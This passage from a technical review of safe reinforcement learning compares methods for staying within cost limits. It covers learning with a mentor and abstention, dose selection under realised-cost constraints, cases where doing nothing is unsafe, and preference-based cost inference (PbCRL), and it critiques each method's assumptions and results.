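Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm can succeed if every input is too unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L = 1 and every input is at a distance of 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every round or lose 999 every round. An agent that never commits misses a total reward of 1,000 in the first case, and one that commits even once loses 999 in the second.

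Abstaining is a known safe action in the strict sense, with a known reward in every round, but it gives no information about committing. The agent can learn only because it also knows L, the noise level and an input for which committing is beneficial. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the agent has a safe fallback. They point out that earlier methods with a safe fallback usually assume a limit on the violation in any single round and a known amount of slack. Their method instead assumes a limit on how quickly the reward can fall as inputs become less familiar.

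The trusted region grows with the length of the run. With L = 1, a single commitment can have an expected loss of about 7 in a run of 1,000 rounds and about 14 in a run of a million. Allowing larger losses in longer runs makes sense if later rewards can compensate for them, but not if the loss is a patient's life. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every run, because a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss.

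### A dose of zero

The learner in *Safety by Design* chooses a dose a between 0 and 1 for each patient. The patient's features form a vector x, and the realised cost is

C = g(a) · (⟨μ, x⟩ + noise),

where μ is unknown and g is a known increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The reward has the same form with a different unknown vector. A higher dose therefore increases both the expected cost and the size of the random fluctuations.

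To keep the realised cost within τ with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

g(a) · (⟨μ, x⟩ + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ bounds the noise. Before the first patient, the learner replaces ⟨μ, x⟩ with the largest value it could have, M, which follows from known limits on the lengths of μ and x. With τ = 0.5, κ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and M = 1, the first dose may have up to 38% of the full effect.

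The model's assumptions make the zero dose a known safe action, and known bounds imply that a range of small doses is also safe, much like Safe-LUCB's ball around the origin. The paper nevertheless presents not needing a known safe action as an advantage over earlier methods.

In theory, the model also lets the learner learn as much from a dose with 1% of the full effect as from a full dose, because dividing the reading by g(a) gives ⟨μ, x⟩ plus noise of the same size at every dose. This depends on all the noise shrinking with the dose. If a thermometer has an error of 0.1 degrees at every dose, dividing by 0.01 turns that into an error of 10 degrees.

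The regret is of order (1 + M/τ) · d√T, ignoring logarithms, for d features. In the experiments, the method exceeded the cost limit in 0.02% of rounds. A version that limited only the expected cost, as Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithms do, exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on τ. This gap mainly reflects the difference between the two constraints, because the second version was not designed to control realised costs. The paper also tests the method on battery data, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost, but it takes the true parameters from a linear model fitted to the same dataset.

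The safety guarantee applies to each round separately. To keep the chance of even one violation among 10,000 patients to about 5%, a clinic could set δ to 0.000005, which would reduce the largest first dose in the example from 38% to about 33% of the full effect. The 5% does not include the chance that the confidence set is wrong.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

A zero dose has no side effects, but the untreated disease may still harm the patient. Whether zero is a safe action therefore depends on which harms the cost function includes.

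As a simplified example, suppose a clinic must choose an insulin dose for patients who produce none themselves. Too much insulin is dangerous, and so is none. One patient needs 20 to 30 units and another needs 40 to 60, so if the clinic can't tell which patient it is treating, no dose is safe for both. A learner that relies on the zero action would start by giving no insulin, which would harm either patient.

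The same problem arises for a car at high speed. Letting go of the controls has consequences, and even braking can be dangerous if another car is close behind. An aircraft in flight can't abstain at all. Designers here have to find a safe manoeuvre for each situation, so they again need to know a safe action in every state.

This affects abstaining as much as giving a zero dose, because abstaining has a reward of 0 for every input in Liaw and Plaut's model. A mentor can still help if the mentor can choose an active treatment and does so quickly enough.

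### When people cannot write down the cost

Most of the methods so far assume that someone has defined the cost, which is difficult for a robot that should avoid making people uncomfortable or a car that should not drive too aggressively. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) lets people judge examples instead. A person sees two trajectories, records of what the agent did over a period of time, and says which is preferable and whether each is safe.

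The method, PbCRL, learns a cost score Ĉ for each trajectory, with zero as the safety threshold. It models the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 as

1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons. It can rank every trajectory correctly and still give a wrong estimate of the average cost, which the constraint limits.

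Suppose the true limit is 20. Nine drives cost 10 each, and a tenth costs 200 because one collision leads to several more. The average is 29, so the policy is unsafe. A learned model might give the nine safe drives a score of −0.3 and the unsafe one a score of 2. The model ranks and labels every drive correctly, but the average score is −0.07, so the policy appears safe.

Li and colleagues correct for this with a "dead zone", which pushes the scores of unsafe trajectories further above zero. With a dead zone of 1, the tenth drive might score 3 instead of 2. The average would then be 0.03, and the policy would fail the test. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives more weight to high costs, but not that it gives the right amount. In their tests, a dead zone of 0.1 was too small, and one of 2 made the agent too cautious.

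The table shows average results for a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The cost limit is 20.

| Method | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true costs | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| PbCRL | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| PbCRL without new labels during training | 24.8 | 22.7 |
| Standard Bradley–Terry model | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| RLSF, which learns a cost of 0 or 1 | 5.8 | 8.2 |

PbCRL's average cost was below the limit in all six robot tasks, though each result averages only five runs. Labels collected in advance were not enough (third row), because the agent produces new kinds of trajectory as its policy changes, and people have to judge some of those too.

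This requires less of people than writing down a cost function, but their judgements have to be consistent. Li and colleagues assume that the judgements contain no errors, which they name as a limitation. Comparisons also don't show how much worse one outcome is than another, which is why the method needs the dead zone.

PbCRL can't replace a seed for a learner that must be safe from the first round. It limits only the expected total cost, and the agent may exceed that limit while learning. People also judge a trajectory after it has happened, whereas a mentor answers before the agent acts. To learn what counts as unsafe, the method needs examples of unsafe behaviour, which must come from simulations or past accidents unless the agent is to cause the harm itself.
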